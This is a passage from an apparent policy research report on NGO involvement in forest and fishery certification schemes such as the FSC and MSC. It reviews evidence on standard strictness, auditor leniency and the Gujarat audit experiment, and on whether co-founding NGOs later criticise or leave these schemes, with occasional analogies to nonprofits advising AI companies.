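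Van der Ven's measure comes closer to NGO co-design because it records whether one or more existing NGOs supplied most of a label's initial funding or the impetus for creating it. Van der Ven scored each of the 123 organisations on up to 38 recommended practices, such as publishing its standards, consulting affected groups and penalising companies that break the rules. Scores could run from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.54. The FSC came first with 0.97, and the MSC was third with 0.92.

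Labels that NGOs started scored higher even after van der Ven allowed for size, sector and other characteristics. The estimate implies that an NGO origin would raise an average label's score from 0.54 to about 0.69. Private labels scored lower than government ones by slightly more than an NGO origin added, so a private label that NGOs started would do about as well as a similar government label. Industry funding made no clear difference to the overall score, but industry-funded labels did worse on involving experts, hiring competent auditors and checking companies thoroughly, which few shoppers would notice.

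These scores measure procedure, not the content of the rules. Two forest labels could consult equally widely while one allowed far more logging. The index also rewards broad participation, which a label started by NGOs is likely to have almost by design. But labels with an NGO origin scored about 0.12 higher on the part of the index that covers auditing and sanctions, which is more relevant to strictness. Results were also mixed in a sample of more than 50 agricultural labels. Those with broader stakeholder engagement put more emphasis on public benefits, but the laxest labels did not tend to have industry sponsors.

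Legal scholars scored the standards of twelve forest and fishery schemes against 26 human rights norms. On most norms, a scheme earned one point if it told companies to consider a right, two if it required them to respect it, and three if it also required them to protect and fulfil it. The average score was 24 out of 72. The FSC came first with 42 and did particularly well on Indigenous rights, including the right to self-determination.

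Who founded a scheme doesn't explain the rest of the ranking well. The industry-led PEFC came in the top five, while the MSC, which WWF helped to found, scored only about 22% and didn't require the consent of Indigenous peoples or local communities. Forest schemes generally beat fishery schemes, and older schemes beat newer ones. This may be partly because Indigenous rights had gained more recognition in forest management than in fisheries. The founders' aims probably mattered too. A conservation group and a fish buyer started the MSC, whereas the FSC has a separate chamber for social interests.

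An NGO may therefore tighten the rules on its own subject and leave the others mostly unchanged. If the same is true in AI, a nonprofit that specialises in cyberattacks could greatly improve a company's cyber thresholds without improving its biological ones.

### Did the NGOs cause the difference?

NGOs might join schemes that are already strict, rather than make schemes stricter, because a strict scheme is less likely to embarrass them. This can't explain the FSC's rules, because environmental groups were among its founders. It also does little to weaken van der Ven's result, which depends on who started or first funded a label, not on who joined later.

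Another worry is that newer labels might have adopted approved structures to score well against the guidelines. Van der Ven reasons that newer labels would then score higher than older ones, and reports no such relationship. However, his full statistical model shows a weak one, significant only at the 10% level, so the check is reassuring but not conclusive.

Selection could also happen before a scheme exists, because NGOs decide which industries to approach and which companies to work with. If they favour sectors where big customers already want strict rules, the rules might have been strict without them. Van der Ven later moved towards this kind of explanation in *Beyond Greenwash* (2019). The book again uses data on 123 organisations, but argues that a label's credibility depends on which businesses use it, not on who creates or manages it. Large retailers are exposed to public criticism,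 so labelling organisations that want them as clients have reason to adopt procedures that critics will accept.

On this account, a label's success is partly a cause of wider participation. As its market grows, the label brings more groups into its decisions to gain legitimacy, and those groups then strengthen its commitment to good procedure. Extra revenue from large clients helps pay for this. The 2015 results already gave this idea some support. The number of countries where shoppers could buy a label's products was the strongest predictor of its score, ahead of whether an NGO had started it.

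The comparison between the FSC and the SFI may instead understate NGOs' influence. The industry founded the SFI as an alternative to the FSC, and without the FSC the industry might have had a weaker scheme or none. If so, NGOs deserve some credit for the SFI's rules as well. Comparisons between AI companies could likewise understate a nonprofit's influence if some companies copy a framework that the nonprofit helped a competitor write.

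None of these comparisons follows a single standard as NGOs gain or lose votes, which would be much better evidence. Still, NGOs probably caused a good part of the gap in forestry. The FSC's extra requirements tend to cost companies money, and most companies have no obvious reason to propose them. One exception is a producer that already faces strict laws at home and wants its competitors to face the same costs. In *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets*, Cashore recommends that reformers look for such allies.

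### Strictness and uptake

Certification is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a new rule can leave. Cashore argues that designers should decide at the outset whether they want a scheme that dominates the market or a demanding model that governments might later turn into law. A model scheme needs only a minority of companies and can set very high standards. A scheme meant to cover the whole market can't put its first members at a serious disadvantage, and most companies won't join until supply and demand have built each other up.

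Leading forest companies in British Columbia and Canada's Maritime provinces eventually withdrew their support for the FSC after it made its standards much tougher than government rules that were already fairly strict. Cashore advises giving companies like these quick approval with no extra hurdles, because the real improvements come from the companies that join later. This is awkward for NGOs, since it means certifying companies that have changed very little.

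Suppose a scheme covers 200 million hectares and produces one unit of environmental benefit on each. A stricter standard that doubles the benefit per hectare raises the total as long as the scheme keeps more than 100 million hectares. But the companies most likely to leave are those that would have had to change the most. If every company that stays already met the new rule, the stricter standard adds no benefit, and the scheme loses whatever benefit the departing companies had been producing.

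The FSC's growth slowed sharply. Depoorter and Marx (2022), in *Seeing the trees for the forest*, found that its certified area rose from 21 million hectares in 2000 to 200 million in 2019, with nearly all of the increase before 2013. The area grew by an average of 18% a year up to 2013 and 1.7% a year afterwards, and it shrank in 2015 and 2019. The number of countries with certified forests peaked at 87 in 2010 and settled at around 80.

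In some countries, the FSC clearly lost market share to its rival, PEFC. Six of South Korea's eight certified forest managers left the FSC in 2018 and 2019, and the FSC's certified area there fell from almost 400,000 hectares to 36,000. PEFC entered the country in 2019 and immediately certified 450,000 hectares. Most of the managers that left the FSC were public agencies, which moved their forests to PEFC. In China, the FSC's area fell from 3.4 million hectares to about 1 million around the time that PEFC arrived and certified about 6 million. Depoorter and Marx suggest that lower costs, less demanding rules or better lobbying could explain such moves, but they don't establish which mattered most.

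Some evidence also comes from countries where PEFC has never operated. In Kenya, Madagascar, Morocco and Zimbabwe, certificates seem to have lapsed because forest managers had not fixed major problems that auditors found, possibly because of the cost. A scheme that ignored the problems would have kept those forests certified.

Strictness can't fully explain the slowdown, however. The FSC's certified area in the United States did not fall between 2008 and 2016, even though its rules there became more prescriptive. In a dozen countries, including Poland and Sweden, the FSC had already certified between 45% and 100% of the forest and had little room to grow. Bolivia's certified area fell after its government changed policy and Western demand weakened following the 2008 financial crisis. Vietnam's grew from about 15,000 hectares to more than 200,000 after its government began to subsidise certification.

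The FSC doesn't always lose members where PEFC is present. In Finland and Chile, many forests now have both certifications, and the FSC has grown where PEFC once dominated. A strict rule probably drives away the most members where an easier label is available and customers don't much mind which one they see. An AI company can avoid strict rules even more easily, because it can find a less demanding adviser or write its policy alone.

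Some critics argue that dependence on the market weakened the FSC from the inside. The FSC needs large companies to supply and sell certified wood. Those companies have far more money and staff than the NGOs they negotiate with, and they can switch to rival schemes. Equal votes in the chambers don't remove these advantages. NGOs then have to choose between accepting compromises and leaving, and when they leave, the scheme loses some of the legitimacy that made it useful. The critics accept that the FSC got opposing groups to agree on new standards, but they complain that it did not transform commercial forestry or stop tropical deforestation.

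The written rules fit only part of this argument. The FSC's US rules became more prescriptive between 2008 and 2016, whereas steady weakening under market pressure should have made them less so. The pressure may instead have affected how widely companies adopted the rules or how firmly auditors applied them.

The case for the FSC is that a standard protects forests only if companies adopt it, and that the FSC could not have reached 200 million hectares without some compromise. A strong treaty was not available as an alternative in 1993, because governments had just failed to agree on one. The FSC also ranked first on van der Ven's index and in the scoring of human rights norms, so its rules compare well with those of other schemes despite any concessions.

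The FSC-certified area later began growing again and reached 226 million hectares by mid-2021. But half of that increase was in Russia, and the FSC suspended trade in certified Russian wood after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries made up barely 4% of the certified area in 2019. Many of their forest managers lack the money and technical skills to meet the standard, and they usually have to make bigger changes because their national laws are less strict.

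## Did certified companies behave better, and did the auditors find out?

A strict standard can fail to change how a company behaves. The company may have met the rules before it applied for certification. It may break the rules without the auditor noticing or reporting it. Or the rules may be strict about something other than the harm people worry about. In any of these cases, an NGO that wins a tougher clause achieves little, so a fair test of its influence has to look at what happens in forests and factories as well as at documents.

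### Effects on forests

Comparing certified forests with all others is misleading. Suppose certified forests lose 1% of their trees a year and uncertified ones lose 3%. If the certified forests were already losing only 1% before they joined, certification saved no trees. Researchers therefore match certified forests with similar uncertified ones and compare how tree loss changed in each group. This accounts for differences between the groups that stay the same over time, but not for changes that coincide with certification, such as a new manager cutting back logging and applying for the label in the same year.

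*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) used this method to study FSC certification in Mexico. Its data followed individual forests over time and covered deforestation, certification, permits and land characteristics. It found that certification had no significant effect on deforestation, according to a survey of such research in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (Isman, 2024).

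The results from Indonesia were better, though mixed. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared FSC-certified timber concessions in Kalimantan with uncertified logging concessions, using data from nearby villages. They estimated that from 2000 to 2008 certification made air pollution 31% less common and lowered deforestation by 5 percentage points. They found no significant effect on fires or core areas of forest, and they found that certification increased perforation (gaps opened inside the forest) by an average of 4 square kilometres. The team's affiliations included WWF, which has helped found several certification schemes, but they published the unfavourable result alongside the favourable ones.

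The Mexican result is closer to the usual finding. Of the six studies of this kind that Isman cites, four found no significant effect, and the Indonesian study is one of the two exceptions. A result that isn't significant may only mean the data were too noisy to detect a modest improvement. Most of these studies measure tree cover, but certification may do more for things that are harder to measure on a large scale, such as workers' safety. Even Simon Counsell, who took part in the FSC's founding and later became one of its harshest critics, accepts there is some evidence of slightly better social conditions.

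A common explanation for weak effects is that the best-run forests join first because joining costs them least, but the evidence for this is mixed too. Isman cites two studies in which certified forests were better managed before certification. In the Mexican study and one other, however, the forests that later gained certificates had been losing trees at least as fast as the rest. Where forests started no better and did not clearly improve, the order of joining can't explain the weak effect. The rules may have been too weak, or the auditors may have failed to enforce them.

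### When the company pays the auditor

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at Ali Enterprises, a factory in Pakistan. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a working-conditions standard created by a nonprofit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, point out that the exits and windows clearly violated that standard. Stricter wording would therefore have made no difference. These facts don't show why the auditors passed the factory. The auditors may have been careless, deceived by the managers, or reluctant to fail a client.

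Forest certifiers have a financial reason to be lenient. The journalist Angeli Mehta reports that more than 80 certifiers compete for the companies that pay them to check compliance with FSC rules. Counsell calls the result "a race to the bottom", since a lenient certifier is more likely to keep its clients. Walter Smith, a former auditor with the Rainforest Alliance, saw no overt bias but thought the pressure to keep clients could lead to it. He also found that large companies can take legal action against a certifier that threatens to suspend them.

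Kim Carstensen, then the FSC's director general, defended the system by noting that it had suspended more than 3,600 certificates since 2018. The suspensions show that certifiers sometimes act against their clients, but not how many certificates they should have suspended. To find that out, someone would have to repeat the auditors' work and compare the results.

### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers did this with factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order there had required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution on three visits and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees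 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed audit system.

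| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who re-checked | Nobody, as far as the auditors knew | Engineering colleges, which re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning |

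Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The ordinary auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, an important air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, the ordinary auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of their readings.

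The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. The reform therefore changed how individual firms behaved, rather than only bringing in more honest ones.

The plants then polluted 28% less, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account from the research network behind the experiment. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when it found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit.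 The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimated fall from 0.21 standard deviations to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Because the researchers tested the reforms as a package, they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests the bonus helped, although it began for every plant in the reformed group at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still make up the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some re-checking.

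In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random and fixed their fees. But 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, found in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of having outside experts repeat the measurements. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. Gujarat is therefore using a version of the reform that the experiment did not test. Two other Indian states considered the model but did not change their own rules.

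National rules followed in August 2025. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment of auditors and bars them from auditing a project if they prepared its environmental impact assessment or management plan, which directly addresses the self-review threat. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause includes audits assigned by a project's own developer among an auditor's tasks, so companies may keep some say over who inspects them.

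### Familiarity, payment and skill

The Gujarat reform changed several things at once in a market that was barely working. Short and colleagues could study payment and familiarity separately. They analysed 16,795 audits by one large company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The audits checked whether suppliers were following labour codes set mostly by the brands they supplied. By comparing audits of the same factory, the researchers could exclude the effect of lasting differences between factories.

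Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. When the factory or its agent paid instead of the brand, auditors reported 8% fewer, or about 5.9. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, they reported 4% fewer, or about 6.2. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and the auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so factories with something to hide are unlikely to have chosen who paid or who audited them.

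Returning auditors may report fewer violations because they have become too friendly with managers, but Short and colleagues suggest that they also tend to look for the problems they found last time and overlook others. Rotation would help with either problem, but so might better training. Each extra course that a team's best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so two courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor. Teams with both men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. Auditors told the researchers that factory workers, who are mostly women, talk more openly to other women.

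These effects look much smaller than the 80% in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things. Duflo and colleagues compared auditors' readings with fresh measurements. Short and colleagues had no independent record of each factory's problems, so they could only compare audits with one another. If every audit missed half the problems, regardless of who paid for it, the 8% gap would not show it.

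### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Forest companies choose and pay their own certifier, and Isman tried to measure what they look for in one. The study uses public audit reports, mainly from the Americas and large parts of Asia, for forests that held an FSC certificate in at least one year from 2015 to 2019. Each report lists the violations the certifier found, which the company must correct to become or stay certified. Isman defines a certifier's rigour as the share of a forest's actual violations that the certifier reports.

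Nobody observes the actual number of violations, so a report that lists few could mean a lenient certifier or a well-run forest. Isman adjusts for many characteristics of the forest and the audit, and for the possibility that better-run forests prefer particular certifiers. After these adjustments, the most lenient certifier still reports about a third as many violations as the most rigorous one.

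Isman then models certification as a yearly sequence. Certifiers first set their fees. Each forest company, knowing roughly how rigorous each certifier is, then decides whether to get certified and by whom, and the chosen certifier audits it. The companies' choices imply that they would pay over $4,000 extra, about 40% of the average fee, for a certifier whose reported violations were one standard deviation lower. They would pay a similar amount to avoid changing certifiers, which limits how much they shop around.

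The FSC has some power over this market through its accreditation body, which inspects certifiers and can suspend them. When it inspects a certifier, the number of violations reported roughly doubles. But companies that face stricter audits can leave the scheme. In Isman's simulations, removing the most lenient certifier cuts participation by almost 6%, but the total number of violations that companies have to correct still rises by 2.5% because the forests that stay get tougher audits. Raising the minimum level of rigour for all certifiers by up to about 250% also keeps that total above its starting level. With larger increases, so many forests leave that the total falls below it.

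The figures depend on strong assumptions, including that companies commit the same violations whichever certifier they expect. In the model, a strict auditor therefore catches bad practice but never deters it. If strict auditors do deter violations, as they seem to have done in Gujarat, the simulations understate the benefits of strict auditing. The simulations also count only violations, so they don't measure the effect on trees.

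Counsell and others had proposed that all audit requests go through the FSC, which would invite bids from certifiers and choose the most rigorous one. According to Counsell, the FSC replied that this was "too difficult and too complicated". Carstensen told Mehta that the FSC would consider milder changes, such as limiting how long a company can keep the same certifier or sending different auditors on each visit. Gujarat already limited how long a company could keep the same auditor when auditors there were misreporting more than a quarter of their readings.

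### How much depends on the rules, and how much on checking?

Pollution fell during the Gujarat experiment even though the legal limits stayed the same. Better checking can therefore change conduct without a change in the rules, at least when the reports go to a regulator that can cut off a factory's electricity. A certification scheme can at most withdraw its label, and a company that doesn't much value the label can ignore that threat.

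The best evidence here on the opposite case, a change in the rules, comes from the FSC's 2014 decision to protect intact forest landscapes, which are large areas free of roads and industrial logging. Companies had to preserve at least 80% of any such area within a certified forest. Isman and co-authors compared Russian concessions that contained intact forest with those that didn't, before and after the change. The new rule clearly made concessions with intact forest less likely to join the FSC or stay in it, but its effect on the forests is much less certain. The researchers found some signs of better conservation in the certified concessions, but no reduction in tree loss inside the intact areas.

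However, audits can't make up for a permissive rule. Mehta describes a German study that compared a certified and an uncertified logging site in Russia and found that loggers had removed about 97% of the timber at both. The FSC allows clear-cutting of up to 90% in northern forests dominated by conifers, on the grounds that fires and storms do much the same. The study covered only two sites, but an honest auditor might have found little to object to at the certified one. Carstensen said the findings had prompted the FSC to re-examine its Russian standard, which is the right response if the standard itself is the problem.

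The evidence that checking matters is stronger than the evidence that wording matters, partly because researchers have run a randomised experiment on checking and apparently none on wording. The evidence should still worry anyone who hopes to make AI companies safer by improving their frameworks. An AI company usually chooses its own outside testers, which is closer to Gujarat's ordinary system than to the reformed one. There are too few qualified testers to copy random assignment easily, but a second team could repeat some of the first team's tests on the same model, as the engineering colleges did with chimneys and drains. The second team would need the company's permission unless the framework already guaranteed access. An adviser who could win only one new clause might therefore do better to ask for that guarantee than for a lower threshold.

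## Do NGOs that helped design a scheme go on criticising it?

Some clearly do. WWF co-founded the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) and has since objected to several of its certifications and called for changes to its standard. Other groups have quit schemes they belonged to. But critics publish objections and press releases, while a decision to keep quiet leaves no record, so the famous cases probably make founders look more outspoken than they are. Statistical studies, which also cover quieter groups, are less reassuring. None of them directly measures whether a group that helped write a company's rules later criticises that company less for the same conduct.

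### Protest after a collaboration

In the late 1990s Greenpeace campaigned against Coca-Cola over the gases in its refrigerators. The company began working with Greenpeace on refrigeration technology, and Greenpeace stopped campaigning against it on climate change and air emissions. *The Allies Of Others* (Odziemkowska, 2019) reports that protests, boycotts and other challenges by other environmental groups also fell, from an average of four a year in the four years before the collaboration to one every two years in the four years after. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, saw no such drop from working with two conservation groups.

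To see which case was more typical, Odziemkowska and Mary-Hunter McDonnell followed 110 environmental groups and 179 of the largest US companies over ten years. They checked whether a company that collaborated with one group faced fewer challenges from other groups that shared a board member with that group.

They found no significant effect across all collaborations, only an effect when the company and the group worked together without other partners. If a connected group had challenged the company once in the previous year, the model predicted about 0.20 fewer challenges from it in the next. That is nearly every challenge the model would otherwise have predicted, which usually means that the data contain no such challenges. Any one group rarely challenges any one company, so a handful of extra protests could have changed the result substantially.

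*Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024), the larger, published version of the research, covers 136 groups and 600 companies and tries to allow for the fact that companies and groups choose each other. Companies again faced less conflict after working with a well-connected group that had reason to pass on good news about them. Working with a group known for confrontation had a similar effect. In the earlier sample, companies faced an average of 1.38 challenges if their partner had challenged nobody in the previous year, and 0.62 if it had mounted at least one challenge. A company that wants less conflict therefore has most to gain from working with a confrontational group.

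Some companies seem to know this. *The Allies Of Others* quotes a WWF representative saying that Procter & Gamble "needed WWF to ensure that they're not attacked by NGOs" over its pulp purchases. McDonnell's *Radical Repertoires* (2016) examined companies that joined activists in sponsoring boycotts of other targets. These companies had often given in to activists before, and they faced 56% fewer challenges in the year after the partnership, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. One executive hoped that when activists threw rocks, "they'll be hurled at someone else and not at us". These quotes are evidence of intent, which allegations of capture usually lack, but they show only what the companies wanted.

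Less protest isn't necessarily a loss to the public, because the company may have improved. If Coca-Cola bought better refrigerators, for example, it may have deserved fewer protests. Odziemkowska tried to rule out this explanation by comparing collaborations meant to improve a company's own environmental performance with those directed outside the company. The effects on connected groups were almost identical. But both kinds of collaboration were estimated to eliminate nearly all the predicted challenges, so the effects would look alike whatever the cause. The study did not measure whether the companies had changed.

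This research is relevant to unpaid advisers because it covers working relationships as well as gifts. It also suggests that certification may be a poor guide to AI, because certification schemes bring together many companies and groups, and collaborations with several partners had no clear effect on protest. A nonprofit that advises one AI company is in a single-partner collaboration. If the result for those collaborations holds in AI, the separate outside watchdog should not share directors with the adviser. But most of the collaborations studied probably involved no drafting of rules, and the main results concern organisations tied to the partner, not the partner itself.

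### Comments after a donation

US federal agencies have to publish most proposed rules and invite and consider public comments on them. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched these comments with tax records of grants from large companies' charitable foundations. Their sample covers 2003 to 2016 and includes 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received at least one grant.

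In an average year, about 0.175% of company-nonprofit pairs commented on the same rule. A donation from the company to the nonprofit in the same year or the year before was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76%. This compares different years for the same pair, so the increase isn't explained by a constant shared interest, such as drug companies and health charities both caring about health rules. In a stricter model that also accounted for how active each organisation was each year, the increase was 46%. Donations made the year after a comment had no such association in that model, which makes it less likely that companies were rewarding nonprofits for commenting.

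The evidence that nonprofits changed what they wrote is weaker. Bertrand and colleagues measured how similar two comments were by comparing their words, giving more weight to unusual ones. After a donation, a nonprofit's comments were closer to the donor's by 6.1% of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to roughly the 52nd. The result is significant only at the 10% level. With tighter controls for the type of organisation and the agency involved, the estimate falls to 3.2%.

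The pattern has two possible explanations. Nonprofits may have sold their support, or, when a rule that mattered to them came up, companies may have given money to nonprofits that already agreed with them. In 2010, Bank of America's foundation gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes affordable housing. The next year, the bank and the institute both opposed strict conditions on mortgages, including a 20% down payment. The institute had an obvious reason of its own to oppose a rule that would stop poor families from buying homes, and Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse it of deception.

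Other cases look worse. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after the Coca-Cola Foundation gave it $1 million, it called the evidence "unclear". US power companies funded local branches of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and then sought their support for rules that favoured fossil fuels. The NAACP's national office published a paper denouncing the practice, so donations to some branches did not silence the whole organisation.

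Funding is still a problem if a company pays only groups that already agree with it, because a regulator then hears more from those groups and may not know why. *Hall of Mirrors* found that an agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to a company's comments when a nonprofit that the company had recently funded had also commented. An AI company could benefit in the same way by choosing an adviser that already agrees with it.

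The study can't show how a nonprofit behaves when it takes no money. An adviser that refuses fees is safer if the money itself changed what nonprofits did, but may be no different if a donation is mostly a sign of a warm relationship, which an unpaid adviser can also have. The study also measured whether nonprofits agreed with a donor about government rules, not whether they stayed silent about the donor's own conduct. A charity can side with a bank on mortgage rules and still criticise it for mistreating customers.

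### WWF and the fishery label

WWF has no vote on the MSC's rules, but like anyone else it can comment while a certifier assesses a fishery and formally object if the certifier decides to approve it.

Objections were expensive to file and hard to win. By 2013 an objector had 15 days after the final report to file and had to pay about $8,000, down from $15,000 earlier. The MSC then picked an adjudicator, usually a lawyer, from its own list. To overturn a score as arbitrary or unreasonable, the objector had to show that "no reasonable certification body could have reached such a decision". Even after a successful objection, the certifier decided what to do next.

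*A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) found that only one of the 19 objections filed by then had stopped a certification. Marine Scotland, a government body, filed that one, so no NGO's objection had yet stopped a certification. Fisheries that gained or kept their certificates despite an objection produced 35% of the MSC's certified catch. Christian and colleagues conclude that the MSC's principles are too lenient, but they were not neutral, since several of them worked for groups that had filed objections, including Greenpeace and Oceana.

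The tally is also a poor measure of who was right about the fish, because the adjudicator mostly had to decide whether the certifier had been unreasonable. During the certification of Pacific hake, for example, a new stock assessment showed that the fish were at greater risk than managers had believed. The adjudicator ruled that the certifier was entitled to leave the assessment out.

WWF bodies joined three of the 19 objections, a respectable record for a co-founder, and no other group on the list joined more. But WWF's first came in 2006, six years after the MSC certified its first fishery, and WWF did not join the four objections that other groups filed between 2001 and 2004. It may have wanted to give a young scheme time, or found those fisheries acceptable. The table also includes two later disputes over tuna.

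| Fishery | Main issue | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand hoki, 2006 | Trawling damage to the seabed and seabird deaths | Certified |
| North Sea plaice, 2011 | Trawling damage to the seabed | Certified |
| Suriname seabob shrimp, 2011 | Too little data on catch limits and harm to other species | Certified |
| Indian Ocean tuna | Reliance on Somali pirates to limit fishing | The adjudicator told the certifier to review its approval |
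| East Atlantic bluefin tuna, 2020 | Evidence on how quickly the stock could recover | Certified after the certifier revised its report |

ICSF, a group that supports fishing communities, reported that WWF described the Indian Ocean case as the first successful objection to a major fishery in the MSC's history. WWF also wrote a report that alleged "troubling, systemic flaws" in MSC certification and argued that no tuna fishery in the Indian Ocean should pass. The public learned of the report through a leak, according to Innovation Forum's *Certification all at sea*. WWF was therefore more critical of the MSC than its own publications showed.

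The MSC counts objections differently. Its later tally covers 46 assessments since 2001, and only two of those fisheries failed to get a certificate. But the MSC also reports that four in five objections led to some change in the assessment, and that adjudicators dismissed only a little over 10% with no changes after a hearing. In *Independent adjudicator issues final decision in Russia Sea of Okhotsk pollock fishery*, the MSC credits a WWF objection with some of the changes to that assessment and expects better information about the fishery as a result. Both tallies can be right, because an objector almost never stops a certificate but often gets a smaller concession, which may be a new study or a corrected paragraph.

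The bluefin dispute shows how little an objection can change. WWF and the Pew Charitable Trusts raised four objections in January 2020, and the adjudicator upheld one, about how long the fish take to grow and reproduce, as SeafoodSource's *Assessors must reconsider parts of potential bluefin MSC certification* reported. After the certifier revised its report, the adjudicator asked for minor amendments and declared the objections resolved, according to MSC's *Assessment of bluefin tuna fisheries*. The fishery got its certificate with seven conditions, but these may not have resulted from the objections, since certifiers also set conditions when nobody objects.

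WWF responded that the case proved "the need to reform the MSC standard and assurance system". SeafoodSource's *Usufuku Honten gets MSC nod for Atlantic bluefin, over WWF objections* reported that the MSC called the two groups' contributions "essential and welcome" and pointed to signs that they had influenced the adjudicator. When a certifier approved a French bluefin fishery that autumn, WWF (2020) did not file an objection, but wrote in an open letter that this "does not in any way mean that we agree". It had concluded that the objections procedure was "ineffective" at preventing premature certification, according to a statement in Perishable News' *New Flawed MSC Certification of Bluefin Tuna Risks Reaching the Mediterranean Market*.

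This record suggests that helping to design a scheme does not permanently silence a group. WWF criticised the standard as well as how certifiers applied it, which would be unlikely if self-review bias were strong, although the MSC had revised its methods since WWF helped to launch it. Criticism was also less risky for WWF than it would be for a nonprofit that can test an AI model only if the company agrees. WWF doesn't need the MSC's permission to study fish stocks, and governments publish much of the science.

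### Groups that left

Simon Counsell, who helped start the FSC, later ran the Rainforest Foundation UK. In 2002 he co-edited a long critical study of the FSC, and he then set up a website, FSC-Watch, to monitor it. He told Mehta that the FSC was supposed to give community forestry an advantage over big industrial companies, but that buyers would not pay extra for the label. But he thinks the scheme works reasonably well in countries that already regulate forestry closely, such as the UK. The FSC's director general agreed that its credibility was a "live issue" and promised members an independent study of the risks to its auditing.

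FERN, a European forest campaign group, tried to change the FSC from within as a member. In 2008 it joined a Swedish conservation society, a timber company, Greenpeace and others in publishing a list of changes they said the FSC needed to make to regain its credibility. One criticism at the time was that the FSC's accreditation body had only three managers to oversee 8,000 certificates, too few to deal with a backlog of complaints. By 2011 there were more than 22,000 certificates and still three managers. FERN gave up its membership that June.

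Greenpeace International stayed until 2018, ten years after that joint statement. Groups have also left schemes outside forestry. In 1998, unions broke with the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories that make clothes for big brands. Two digital rights groups have left bodies they shared with technology companies. In 2013, the Electronic Frontier Foundation left the Global Network Initiative, which sets principles on privacy and free expression for internet and telecoms companies. In 2020, Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which brings AI companies together with nonprofits and academics.

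A group's conduct before it left a scheme is better evidence of its independence and influence than the exit itself. An exit can be read as proof that the group had kept its independence, since a captured group would have stayed, or as proof that nobody inside was listening to it. Both can be true, because a group can be independent without having influence.

Membership of the FSC fairly clearly did not silence FERN, which published its demands three years before it left in 2011. The number of accreditation managers suggests that FERN had little influence on that point, though the FSC may have met other demands.

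Greenpeace also criticised the FSC in public while it was a member, and it has criticised certification since, including in its 2021 complaint about industry's dominance in ISCC. But for those ten years the FSC could still list Greenpeace as a member, and many buyers of certified wood had probably never heard of the complaints. A group that stays and objects may therefore keep its independence while its name still reassures people about a scheme it no longer trusts. WWF is in a similar position at the MSC, because it will always be one of the council's founders.

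Groups also leave to protect themselves. After the 2010 BP oil spill, environmental groups associated with oil and gas companies pulled back from working with companies in general, according to UC Davis' *Bad Company*, which describes a study of about 500 activist groups. Some of the partnerships they gave up may have been working well, so a group's exit after a scandal at one company is weak evidence about the quality of a scheme run by others.

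### The groups that said nothing

Suppose 30 groups help design various schemes. Five later object in public, three leave, and 22 say nothing publicly. A history based on press coverage would include only the eight critics, and a reader might conclude that helping to write the rules doesn't harm independence. The other 22 may be satisfied, or they may be short of staff, bound by confidentiality or afraid of losing access. Some may be complaining in private, as WWF did in a leaked report on a scheme it had helped found.

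Assuming that silent groups have been captured would be just as wrong. Of the 141 MSC-certified fisheries with available data, 17 had faced a formal objection by the end of 2012. WWF's silence about most of the other 124 could mean that they were well run. To interpret that silence, a researcher needs someone other than the critics to list the fisheries that deserved criticism.

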